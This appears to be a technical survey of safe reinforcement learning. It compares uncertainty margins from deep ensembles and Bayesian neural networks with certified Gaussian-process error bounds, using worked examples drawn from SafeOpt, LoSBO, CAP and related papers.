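# Ensemble and Bayesian neural network uncertainty in place of certified error bounds in safe reinforcement learning

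## Safety constraints, predicted costs and the need for a margin

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the learned behaviour to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or excess speed, under a limit. To respect the limit while it is still learning, the program has to predict the harm before it acts. Predictions have errors, so designers add a safety margin to the predicted harm or subtract one from the limit. In control engineering, the margin usually comes from a certified error bound, a proof that under stated assumptions the prediction is wrong by at most a known amount. Deep reinforcement learning relies on neural networks for its predictions and usually has no such proof, so the margin comes from an uncertainty estimate instead, either the disagreement among several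 networks or the variance of a Bayesian network's prediction.

### The constrained decision problem

Most of this work starts from the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each time step t an agent, the program that makes the decisions, observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. Every step yields a reward r(s, a) and, separately, a cost c(s, a). The task is to

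maximize J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over the randomness of the environment and the policy, γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the cost limit. Some versions drop the discount and sum over a fixed number of steps. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that both averages refer to the environment's true dynamics, which the agent does not know.

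The meaning of the limit depends on how the cost is defined. If the cost is 1 for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, with no discount, then J_c is the expected number of such steps. The chance of at least one contact cannot exceed that number, so a limit of 0.1 keeps it at or below 10%. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) interprets its constraint this way. When costs can be larger, a limit on the average still allows rare runs with very high costs. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) points out that a policy with no cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the rest meets the limit d whenever 0.05 L ≤ d. At d = 10, that permits a cost of 200 in one run out of twenty.

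The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for keeping cost separate from reward, even though a collision penalty would be simpler. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere, if the designer scaled the penalty badly, or if its value estimates extrapolate poorly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds that the separation keeps an agent from accepting harmful behaviour in exchange for reward. However, the separation does not fix poor extrapolation, because the cost still has to be predicted.

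### Two ways to predict a cost

One way to predict a policy's cost is to learn a model of the dynamics and simulate the policy in it. The agent records transitions (state, action, next state) and trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. In a simulated run, called a rollout, the policy chooses an action from the current state, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats. The predicted cost is the sum of the costs at each step. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to evaluate sequences of actions. Its planner samples many sequences, predicts the reward and cost of each, discards those that break the constraint and shifts its sampling toward the best of the rest. After a few rounds it executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.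 The robots in the paper's simulated tasks receive only a yes-or-no signal when they violate a constraint, so the cost function must also be learned from data, in this case with a classifier built from decision trees. Either learned part can introduce errors, and errors accumulate over a rollout because each step starts from the state predicted by the previous one.

The other way skips the simulation. A cost critic is a network that predicts the total future cost of an action under the current policy. Its target, in the notation of *SGPC* (2026), is

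Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ].

Nobody can observe that average directly, so the critic learns from one step at a time. The update rule in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward a target, which is the cost just incurred plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action. If the old estimate is 4, the observed cost is 1, the estimate for the next step is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the estimate rises to 4.15. Because the target includes the critic's own estimate, an estimate that is too low for one state also lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it.

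Many systems combine the two. As and colleagues simulate a short stretch in a learned model and use cost critics to estimate what follows.

### Tightening the constraint

Suppose the limit is 10 and a plan has a predicted cost of 9.5. The agent executes the plan because 9.5 ≤ 10. If the prediction was too low by 1, the true cost is 10.5 and the plan is unsafe.

Control engineers deal with this by constraint tightening, a standard part of robust model predictive control. Model predictive control steers a system by using a model to plan a few steps ahead, applying the first control input, and planning again from the resulting state. The robust version assumes that disturbances and model errors stay within a known range, and it tightens the limit by the largest prediction error possible within that range. In the example, the planner tests plans against 10 − 1 = 9 and rejects the one at 9.5.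 In general, if the error is at most ε for every plan the planner might consider, then a predicted cost of at most d − ε guarantees a true cost of at most d. The error bound must hold for every such plan because the planner uses the predictions to choose among them.

The tightened limit also rejects some safe plans, such as one with a predicted cost of 9.5 and a true cost of 9.2, which lowers performance. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) writes the tightened limit as h − δ, notes that tightening usually hurts performance, and searches for the smallest δ that still covers every admissible disturbance.

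The margin also changes along the plan. The planner measures the present state, so it needs no margin there. For a state several steps ahead, the margin has to cover all the disturbances that could accumulate on the way, less whatever feedback control has corrected. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) builds the constraint tightening from the set of these accumulated disturbances. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model Predictive Control on a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum* (2026) gives an example for a balancing robot whose input voltage is disturbed by at most 0.075 volts. The error allowance at each step is 0.815 times the previous allowance plus the one-step allowance. Relative to the first step, the allowances are 1, 1.8, 2.5 and so on, levelling off near 5.4. They are valid only if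 the disturbance never exceeds 0.075 volts.

The size of a learned model's error depends on where the data are. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that crosses bumpy ground under a speed limit of 0.6. The terrain model is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that returns both a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. The planner requires |v| + βσ ≤ 0.6, where v is the predicted speed, σ its standard deviation and β a number the designer picks. At β = 0 the car broke the speed limit. At β = 2 it violated the limit less but did worse on its task objective. Adding measurements from a stretch of ground that the original data had missed reduced σ, and the car then did its task better without violations, with β still at 2.

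### The margin in deep reinforcement learning

The deep-learning version has the same shape:

predicted cost + κ × uncertainty ≤ d.

The factor κ (kappa) sets how much cost the designer adds for each unit of uncertainty. It also converts units, since the uncertainty may be in metres or radians while the cost is a number of collisions. At κ = 0 the agent uses the predicted cost unchanged. If the earlier plan with a predicted cost of 9.5 has an uncertainty of 0.3, its padded cost is 9.8 at κ = 1, which passes, and 10.1 at κ = 2, which fails. But a neighbouring plan with a predicted cost of 9.3 and the same uncertainty would pass at κ = 2, and if its error is also 1, its true cost is 10.3, which is over the limit. Covering an error of 1 at this uncertainty takes a κ of at least 3.4, rounding up, and the designer would have to know the error to calculate that.

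In practice, people tune κ. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) adds κ × u to the cost of every simulated step, where u is the uncertainty at that step. Ma and colleagues tried fixed κ values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on a simulated running robot with a speed limit and on a car-racing game in which the wheels must not skid. The agents often broke the constraint when κ was 0 or 0.1, and often failed to learn the task when it was 10.

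The uncertainty estimate most often comes from a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights and often on different portions of the data. Training pushes the networks toward the same answer where data are plentiful, but their answers tend to drift apart where data are scarce because each network extrapolates differently. The ensemble spread, usually the standard deviation of the answers, serves as the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues apply this to a dynamics model. Each network trains on a subset of the transitions, and the mean and variance of their outputs give the prediction and its uncertainty. Hou and colleagues train an ensemble of five cost critics, with a random mask that hides about a fifth of the samples from each critic at each update. If five such critics predict 9.1, 9.3, 9.5, 9.7 and 9.9, the mean is 9.5 and the spread is about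 0.28. A variant in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops κ and uses the highest of four critics' predictions, which the paper describes as a heuristic. The five critics of Hou and colleagues learn from one shared target, so an error in that target shifts all five together and leaves the spread small. Hou and colleagues state that agreement among the critics does not certify safety.

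Ordinary training produces one setting of a neural network's weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network treats the weights as unknown. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings before any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior, which gives more probability to the settings that explain the data well. A prediction is an average over the posterior, and its uncertainty is the posterior variance, which measures how much the prediction varies across the settings that remain plausible. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size, so As and colleagues use an approximation called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which records the weights at successive points of training and fits a bell curve to them. Each draw from that curve is a complete model of the environment. Rolling out one policy in five draws gives five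 predicted costs, whose spread is used in the same way as an ensemble's. They chose SWAG because it needs less computation and memory than an ensemble. The uncertainty estimate depends on the prior and the approximation as well as the data, and Schoellig and colleagues still describe obtaining reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks as a non-trivial problem.

### Which uncertainty the margin needs

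A delivery robot that has crossed an icy yard twice without slipping has too little data to estimate accurately how often its wheels slip there. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of data, and more crossings would reduce it. Even with the exact slip rate, the robot could not predict whether it will slip on the next crossing, because some randomness in the environment remains no matter how much data is collected. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty.

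The constraint J_c ≤ d limits an average cost, which already includes the effect of slips. The margin covers the epistemic error in the predicted average. Ensemble spread suits this purpose when each network predicts a mean, as the critics of Hou and colleagues do. Ma and colleagues also use disagreement between networks as u in their image-based version. When they work with direct state measurements, however, each network predicts the next state and estimates its noise, and u is the largest of those noise estimates, regardless of how far the networks disagree about the next state. The formula is the same in both versions, but a noise estimate can be small in a region where the networks had almost no training data and contradict one another.

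Replacing a proven bound with one of these numbers therefore carries two risks. First, the number may be wrong outside the training data. Earlier policies produced those data, and a new policy may lead to states that none of them visited, which is where the agent most needs the margin. Second, the number may be wrong for the policy that the optimizer picks, even if the margin is large enough for 95 policies out of 100. The optimizer compares many policies and returns one that has a high predicted reward and passes the cost check, but a policy can pass because its cost is low or because the prediction and the margin are both too small. Policy optimization can exploit the inaccuracies of a learned model, a risk that As and colleagues warn about. This is related to the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, where an option chosen for its good estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

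## What a certified error bound asserts

A certified error bound rules out both failures if its assumptions are true. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves such a bound, and much of the work on safe learning relies on it. The paper studies the bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks an option, sees a noisy reward and tries to find the best option. The same theorem applies to a learned model of a robot's dynamics.

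### The Gaussian process bound

Let f be the unknown function. For a robot, the input z is a state together with an action, and f(z) is one coordinate of the next state, such as its position. After n noisy observations, a Gaussian process gives a prediction μ_n(z) and a standard deviation σ_n(z) at every input. The theorem reads:

With probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs z and all rounds n,

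|μ_n(z) − f(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z), where β_n = B + R √( 2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

The designer chooses δ, the permitted chance that the bound fails. The noise in the observations must be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning that it averages zero whatever happened before and that large values are roughly as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation R. Noise that averages zero and always lies between −R and R qualifies. The information gain γ_n is the most the program could learn about f from n observations, wherever it takes them.

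The kernel k(z, z′) specifies how similar the values of f at inputs z and z′ are expected to be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/(2l²)), where s is the distance between the inputs and l is the length scale. It equals 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three, so a measurement has little influence on predictions more than three length scales away. With this kernel in d dimensions, γ_n grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1).

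Every kernel also defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of such sums. Each function in the set has a norm, which is larger if the function takes large values or changes quickly. The theorem requires f to belong to this set with a norm of at most B, which the designer must know in advance.

With B = 2, R = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.01, β_n is about 2.56. Where σ_n(z) is 0.05, the prediction is off by at most 0.13. Lowering the allowed failure probability δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β_n only to 2.64, but doubling B to 4 raises it to 4.56. Far from the data, σ_n returns to its starting value, which is 1 for this kernel. The bound is still valid there, but it is wide: f lies within 2.56 of the prediction, and B accounts for 2 of that 2.56.

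To prove the bound, Chowdhury and Gopalan split the prediction error into a part due to missing data and a part due to noise. The first part is at most the norm of f times σ_n(z). The second is at most σ_n(z) times a random number that is the same for every z, so they only need to bound that number. They show that with probability 1 − δ it stays below the square-root term in every round.

The probability is only over the noise, because f is fixed. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe the Gaussian process as "only an aid to algorithm design", so the bound does not assume that f was drawn from the prior. Each new input may also depend on all earlier observations, which suits an agent that collects its own data.

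*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to each coordinate of the next state and divides δ by the number of coordinates so that all the bounds hold simultaneously. It too assumes a known B, and notes that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions on the dynamics. These bounds cover the error of a single predicted step, so a bound on the total cost must also account for how errors build up over a rollout.

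### Pointwise and uniform coverage

In the theorem, "with probability at least 1 − δ" comes before "for all inputs z", so the bound holds for all inputs simultaneously with that probability. This is uniform coverage. Reversing the order gives pointwise coverage, which is much weaker. It guarantees only that, for each input z, the error at z is within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ, so a different input can fail in each data set. Chowdhury and Gopalan point out that their result is uniform, whereas a similar earlier result held only for a single fixed input.

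Suppose twenty plans each have a true cost of 10. A model trained on any data set predicts 10 for nineteen of them and 5 for one picked at random, with a margin of 1 on each prediction. The interval for a plan named in advance contains the true cost 95% of the time, but the interval for the plan with the lowest predicted cost never does.

A uniform bound prevents this because, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the data, it holds at every input simultaneously. It therefore covers whatever input an optimizer later selects, and the probability of failure stays at most δ even if the optimizer compares millions of plans.

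"For all rounds n" gives the same protection over time, because the theorem covers every round with one δ. Suppose an agent instead retrains its model after each of 100 episodes and relies each time on a separate statement that holds with 99% probability. If the failures are independent, all 100 statements hold with a probability of only 37%.

### When the kernel is wrong

The certificate's reliability depends on the kernel. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, tested this with a version of the theorem that is easier to compute because it replaces γ_n, a worst case over all possible data, with a quantity calculated from the data at hand. They generated 50 functions with known norms, drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy points from each, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band μ ± βσ.

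With the correct kernel, β averaged between 4.2 and 5.0 as δ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the band contained the function every time. The band also contained the functions when the model used a length scale of 0.2 and the true length scale was 0.5. The paper proves that the bound still holds when the length scale is too short, in which case the model allows for more variation than there is.

The opposite error, using a length scale of 0.5 for functions generated with 0.2, broke the guarantee. The band failed more often than δ allows for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. The computed β was slightly smaller than with the correct kernel, so the formula did not reveal the error. The failures appeared with only one of the paper's two methods for generating test functions, which suggests that a bound can pass a simulation study and still be wrong for functions the study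 did not produce.

In practice, people usually fit the length scale to the data, which the theorem does not cover. Fiedler and his co-authors also proved a wider bound that allows for a limited mismatch between the kernels. It contained every test function, but its average width was about 95 units on data with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) likewise treats the standard confidence bounds as invalid when f lies outside the assumed set of functions.

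### Replacing β with a constant

Many implementations never calculate β_n. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) lists published systems that set it to 2, 3 or 4. These systems are versions of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying one setting after another. A setting is safe if its performance f(z) is above a threshold h. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe and tries a new one only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is above h. If the chosen β_n makes the confidence band too narrow, SafeOpt may try an unsafe setting on the real machine.

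Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy points and fitted a Gaussian process to each set with the correct kernel and noise level. They then checked whether the function stayed within β = 2 standard deviations of the predicted mean, the usual 95% interval at a single point under a normal distribution. On average, the function left this band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied greatly from one function to another. The theorem would need a β of at least 10, because the function's norm alone contributes 10.

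They then ran SafeOpt. On one function, which they chose for its many violations, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. With the theoretical β and the correct B of 10, none did. With the theoretical formula but a guessed B of 2.5, 1,338 did, although a δ of 0.01 should have limited this to about 100. The table gives the results over all 100 functions. Final performance measures how far the value of the best setting found had risen from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

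| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Theoretical β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Theoretical β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Theoretical β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Averaged over the functions in the table, about 96% of runs with β = 2 were safe, which fits users' reports of success with such constants. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) defends its simplified choice of β as safe in practice and more efficient for exploration than the theoretical one. But the theorem's guarantee holds for each function separately, and a user has only one machine. If that machine resembles the worst function in the table, more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. The user cannot safely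 check this by trying several values of β, because the trials could cause the violations that the method is meant to prevent.

With the correct bound, nearly a third of the runs never started, because a wide band can leave no new setting that the algorithm may regard as safe. This helps explain why people choose constants, and why they cannot simply use a very large B.

### Where B comes from

Nobody has a reliable way to obtain B, the bound on the norm, for a real machine. Engineers often know the top speed of a motor or the largest force on a joint, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, find that there is currently no way to derive B from such knowledge. They conclude that nobody can ensure a SafeOpt-type algorithm is safe in practice as long as its safety depends on B. Similarly, *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly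 Bandit Exploration* (2025) describes estimating the worst-case model error as impossible in general, and assumes a known B so that it can be estimated.

To estimate B from data, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how quickly an interpolated curve approaches the function as samples accumulate. The method needs noise-free samples and safe access to the function. These requirements are realistic when the function is an existing controller that an engineer wants to approximate on a computer, but a robot that does not yet know which actions are safe lacks safe access.

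Other recent work improves different parts of the theorem. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound that holds with certainty when the noise has a known limit. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several uniform bounds in a simulated safe-control task, where the choice of bound changed how often the controller succeeded. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces the computation, but still requires B and adds a term for its approximation error.

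### Why deep networks have no usable equivalent

The Gaussian process bound works because, if the norm of f is at most B, the error due to missing data provably cannot exceed B σ_n(z). Problems with finitely many states and actions have a similar bound based on how often the agent has tried each action. For an ordinary deep ensemble, no known property of the environment puts a usable limit on the ratio of error to spread. Five networks trained only on dry floors may all predict good grip on ice. Their spread is then close to zero and their error is large, so no moderate value of κ would make the margin wide enough.

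*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) explains that safety guarantees developed for Gaussian processes do not extend to Bayesian neural networks, because the networks' predictive distributions are not Gaussian and cannot be computed exactly. The proof in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise covers Gaussian processes, while the paper's larger experiments use neural ensembles.

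One alternative is to replace the learned uncertainty with an assumed limit on how fast the true function can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. If a measured cost is 4, the noise is at most 0.5 and L is 2, the true cost at an input 1.5 away is at most 4 + 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 7.5. This bound holds with certainty at every input and requires no kernel.

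*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses this rule in a variant of SafeOpt called LoSBO. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try next, but no longer to determine whether that setting is safe, so the user can tune β freely. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. The experiment set L 10% above the value computed from the true function. Outside a simulation, an engineer would have to derive L from physics or a detailed simulator. Fiedler and colleagues consider this more realistic than deriving B, but warn that estimating L by experiment would again require safe measurements.

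The neural network's Lipschitz constant is easier to obtain because its weights are available, but it describes only the predictions, not the environment. A network that predicts zero everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and may be wrong by any amount. Bounding a network's error between data points requires the Lipschitz constants of both the network and the function it approximates. If they add up to 2 and the error at a data point is 0.1, the error 0.05 away from that point is at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2.

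That margin is useful only close to the data, and staying close everywhere takes too many points as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with ten points along each axis needs ten billion points in ten dimensions, and many robots have state spaces with more dimensions than that. The margin also requires a finite Lipschitz constant, and a cost that is 1 when a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise has none if the robot's position varies continuously.

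### Certifying a Bayesian network's own predictions

Wicker and colleagues treat a trained Bayesian neural network as the dynamics and prove a minimum probability that a policy will reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe region. Their method divides the state space into small cells and works backwards from the goal. For each cell, it computes a lower limit on the probability of moving to cells that already have a certificate, assuming the worst starting point within the cell. This gives each cell a guaranteed minimum probability of success that doesn't rely on a limited number of simulated runs.

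Wicker and colleagues state that this guarantee is valid with respect to a specific posterior over the network's weights. To show how much the choice of posterior matters, they steered a simulated object around obstacles using two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Variational inference is faster and fits a bell curve to the weights. For policies learned in the ordinary way, the average certified probability was 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference. The share of simulated runs that succeeded differed much less, at 78.9% and 83.2%.

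Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher certificate to variational inference's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. In their maps, its epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times lower than that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An overconfident model can therefore have a better certificate without a comparable improvement in behaviour. The gap closed when they chose policies to maximize the certified probability, which then averaged 0.789 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.762 for variational inference.

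The calculation also draws new network weights at every time step. A real robot has one fixed set of dynamics, so if the model overestimates the robot's grip, it may do so at every step of a run. Drawing new weights each time lets such errors partly cancel out. Certifying 50 steps for a network with a single layer of 50 hidden units took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and Wicker and colleagues say the method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments.

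Even a much faster version would certify only what happens if the environment behaves as the posterior predicts. Applying the certificate to a real robot would also require an error bound, which deep networks lack, guaranteeing that the predictions are close to the true dynamics in every state the policy might reach.

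## Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

Methods that add an uncertainty penalty to a predicted cost often have a safety proof that assumes an error bound, but the version that runs on a robot replaces that bound with a network's uncertainty estimate. This substitution is easy to follow in Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), which Ma and colleagues published in December 2021, because one paper contains the theorem, the simplified formula, the neural version and the experiments.

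### Collision avoidance in 2017

The penalty is older than the proof. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained networks to predict from a camera image whether a planned manoeuvre would end in a collision. Each network outputs a score f, and the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability. The planner used a padded probability:

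L( mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f ).

The mean and standard deviation come from an ensemble of networks trained on random resamples of the data, with some units switched off at random. λ has the same role as κ. If the mean score is −4 and the standard deviation is 3, the predicted chance of a collision is 1.8% at λ = 0 and 27% at λ = 1. The planner multiplied this probability by a cost that grows with the square of the speed, so the robot slowed down where the networks disagreed.

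Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty penalty made crashes less violent simply by slowing the robot down everywhere. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 improved safety but made task performance much worse. The uncertainty penalty gave a better trade-off between safety and task performance. On a real radio-controlled car, it reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, though that figure comes from two training runs per setting. Kahn and colleagues warned that success depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates, and that a robot with overly optimistic estimates may fail catastrophically.

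### From model error to cost error

Ma and colleagues adapted their theory for such penalties from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which studied agents that learn from a fixed data set and have no safety constraint. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, while CAP adds one to the cost.

The theory starts from the error in a single simulated step. Suppose the model gives a robot a 5% chance of sliding off a path into a ditch, and the true chance is 15%. Sliding into the ditch leads to a future cost of 20, and staying on the path leads to none. At this step the model understates the expected future cost by 0.10 × 20 = 2. The error in a policy's total predicted cost is the discounted sum of these one-step errors over the states the policy visits in the model.

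If a run follows the model for t steps and the real environment afterwards, its expected cost equals the true cost at t = 0 and approaches the predicted cost as t grows. Increasing t by one changes the expected cost by one discounted one-step error, so these errors add up to the gap between the true and predicted costs.

The one-step error depends on the true future cost of each state, which the agent does not know. CAP's cost simulation lemma therefore uses a worst case. Let β be a number that the expected future cost never exceeds in size. Let D(s, a) measure how far the model's distribution of next states is from the true one: it is the largest gap between the two averages of any function with values between −1 and 1. The lemma then gives

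J_c(π) ≤ E_model[ Σ γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + γβ D(s_t, a_t) ) ].

The average on the right is over simulated runs, so with a known cost function and a known β the agent can compute everything in it except D. It needs a substitute u that is never too small:

u(s, a) ≥ D(s, a) for every state s and action a.

With such a u, any policy whose padded cost is at most d in the model also has a true cost of at most d. This is again uniform coverage, applied to the penalty u. Yu and colleagues call a function that meets the condition an admissible error estimator. Their analysis assumes an oracle provides one, but their program uses a heuristic instead.

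### The finite-state theorem

When there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can obtain u by counting. The model predicts next states by their observed frequencies, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following penalty is large enough for every state and action at once:

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) × ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) ),

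where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Changing the 4 to 4K extends the guarantee to all the policies from K rounds of training. Unlike the Gaussian process bound, this one needs no kernel and no norm B. On the other hand, it learns nothing about one action from another. An action that the agent has never tried has an infinite penalty, however well the agent knows the neighbouring states.

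Ma and colleagues tested CAP on an 8 × 8 grid with four actions (up, down, left and right) and a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. That makes 64 states and 256 state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05, the formula reduces to

u ≈ 8.9 / √n.

Training consisted of 30 rounds of 500 samples. If the samples are spread evenly, each pair has about two after the first round, which makes u 6.4, and about 59 after all 15,000, which makes u about 1.16. The theorem measures model error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and cannot exceed 1, so even at the end of training the bound gives no information about the model's accuracy. Covering all 30 training policies raises the constant from 8.9 to 10.3. With the original constant, reducing u to 0.1 takes about 7,900 samples per pair, or 2 million in all. The bound is this loose partly because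 it allows a move to end in any of the 64 cells, although a move can only reach neighbouring ones.

The lemma also multiplies u by γβ to get the penalty. Costs in the grid are 0 or 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so without further knowledge the future cost could be as high as 100, which makes γβ 99. At u = 0.1, the penalty adds 9.9 to the cost of every step. The cost limit is 0.1, and it seems to apply to the average cost per step, since the reported costs near 0.1 and returns near 0.5 would be about a hundred times larger if they were discounted totals. Reducing the penalty below 0.1 would take roughly 20 billion samples. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can be so conservative that no policy satisfies the constraint once the penalty is added.

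The proof by Ma and colleagues also treats two different measures of distance as equal. If the model is certain that the next state is A and it is really B, a function equal to 1 at A and −1 at B has averages that differ by 2, so D is 2. The total variation distance between the same two distributions is 1, so their u covers only half of D. (Some papers define total variation without the factor of one half, and then the two measures agree.) The mistake doesn't matter when costs are never negative, because future costs then lie between 0 and β instead of between −β and β. This halves the largest possible one-step error, so γβu still covers it. If costs can be negative, the penalty should be twice as large.

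### From the theorem to κ/√n

For the experiments on the grid, Ma and colleagues kept the dependence on n and replaced everything else with an adjustable number:

u(s, a) = κ / √n(s, a).

This penalty still shrinks at the right rate as data accumulate and is still larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, but it is no longer tied to δ. The theorem requires κ to be 8.9, whereas the experiments used fixed values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the largest of which is 89 times smaller. At 59 samples per pair, κ = 0.1 gives a u of 0.013.

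Counting doesn't work when states are continuous, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds. For tasks with direct state measurements, CAP therefore sets u to the largest standard deviation that any of its five networks predicts for the next state. When the state has many coordinates, u is the largest overall size of the predicted spread. This measures predicted noise rather than disagreement between the networks, whereas D measures error from lack of data. Ma and colleagues took this penalty from MOPO.

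Kahn and colleagues had explained the problem with using a network's predicted variance this way four years earlier. A network that outputs a mean and a variance learns both only at the training points, so nothing makes it output a high variance for unfamiliar inputs. They concluded that the variance can estimate the noise in the data but does not meaningfully measure the model's own uncertainty, so they used ensembles of networks trained on resampled data.

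In practice, predicted noise does better than this argument suggests. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several penalties with the true prediction error on simulated robots in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on data from some policies and tested them on data from others. The rank correlation, which is 1 when a penalty ranks all the errors correctly, was 0.78 for MOPO's penalty on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and 0.71 on Hopper, a one-legged one. The ensemble's overall standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise, reached 0.82 and 0.79.

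One likely reason for the small gap is that these simulators are deterministic. With no real noise to predict, the networks' variance outputs reflect their remaining errors on the training data, and these errors tend to be larger for movements that are hard to model anywhere.

Lu and colleagues also tested the penalties on runs where they matter most. They trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the true simulator. The correlation fell to 0.58 for predicted noise and 0.61 for the ensemble's standard deviation on HalfCheetah, but did not fall on Hopper.

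A correlation also doesn't measure whether u is large enough. Dividing every u by ten leaves the rank correlation unchanged, but the condition u ≥ D may then fail everywhere. A larger κ can restore the overall scale, but it would still have to be large enough for the state-action pair where u understates the error most. At a correlation of 0.6, such a κ would be far too large for most other pairs.

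The image-based version of CAP does use disagreement, setting u to the variance of five small networks' predictions of the model's next internal state. These variances are tiny, so Ma and colleagues scale them up to roughly the size of the other penalty. The multiplier is 10,000 in the paper's text but 100,000 in its list of settings. With either value, the units of u no longer correspond to a distance between probability distributions, and κ has to compensate for the mismatch.

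When the cost is yes or no, as it is for skidding, the program adds the penalty in yet another place. A network outputs a score that is positive if it predicts a skid, and the program adds the penalty to that score before checking its sign. If the network confidently predicts no skid, the cost can therefore remain zero even with a sizeable penalty, which the lemma would not allow.

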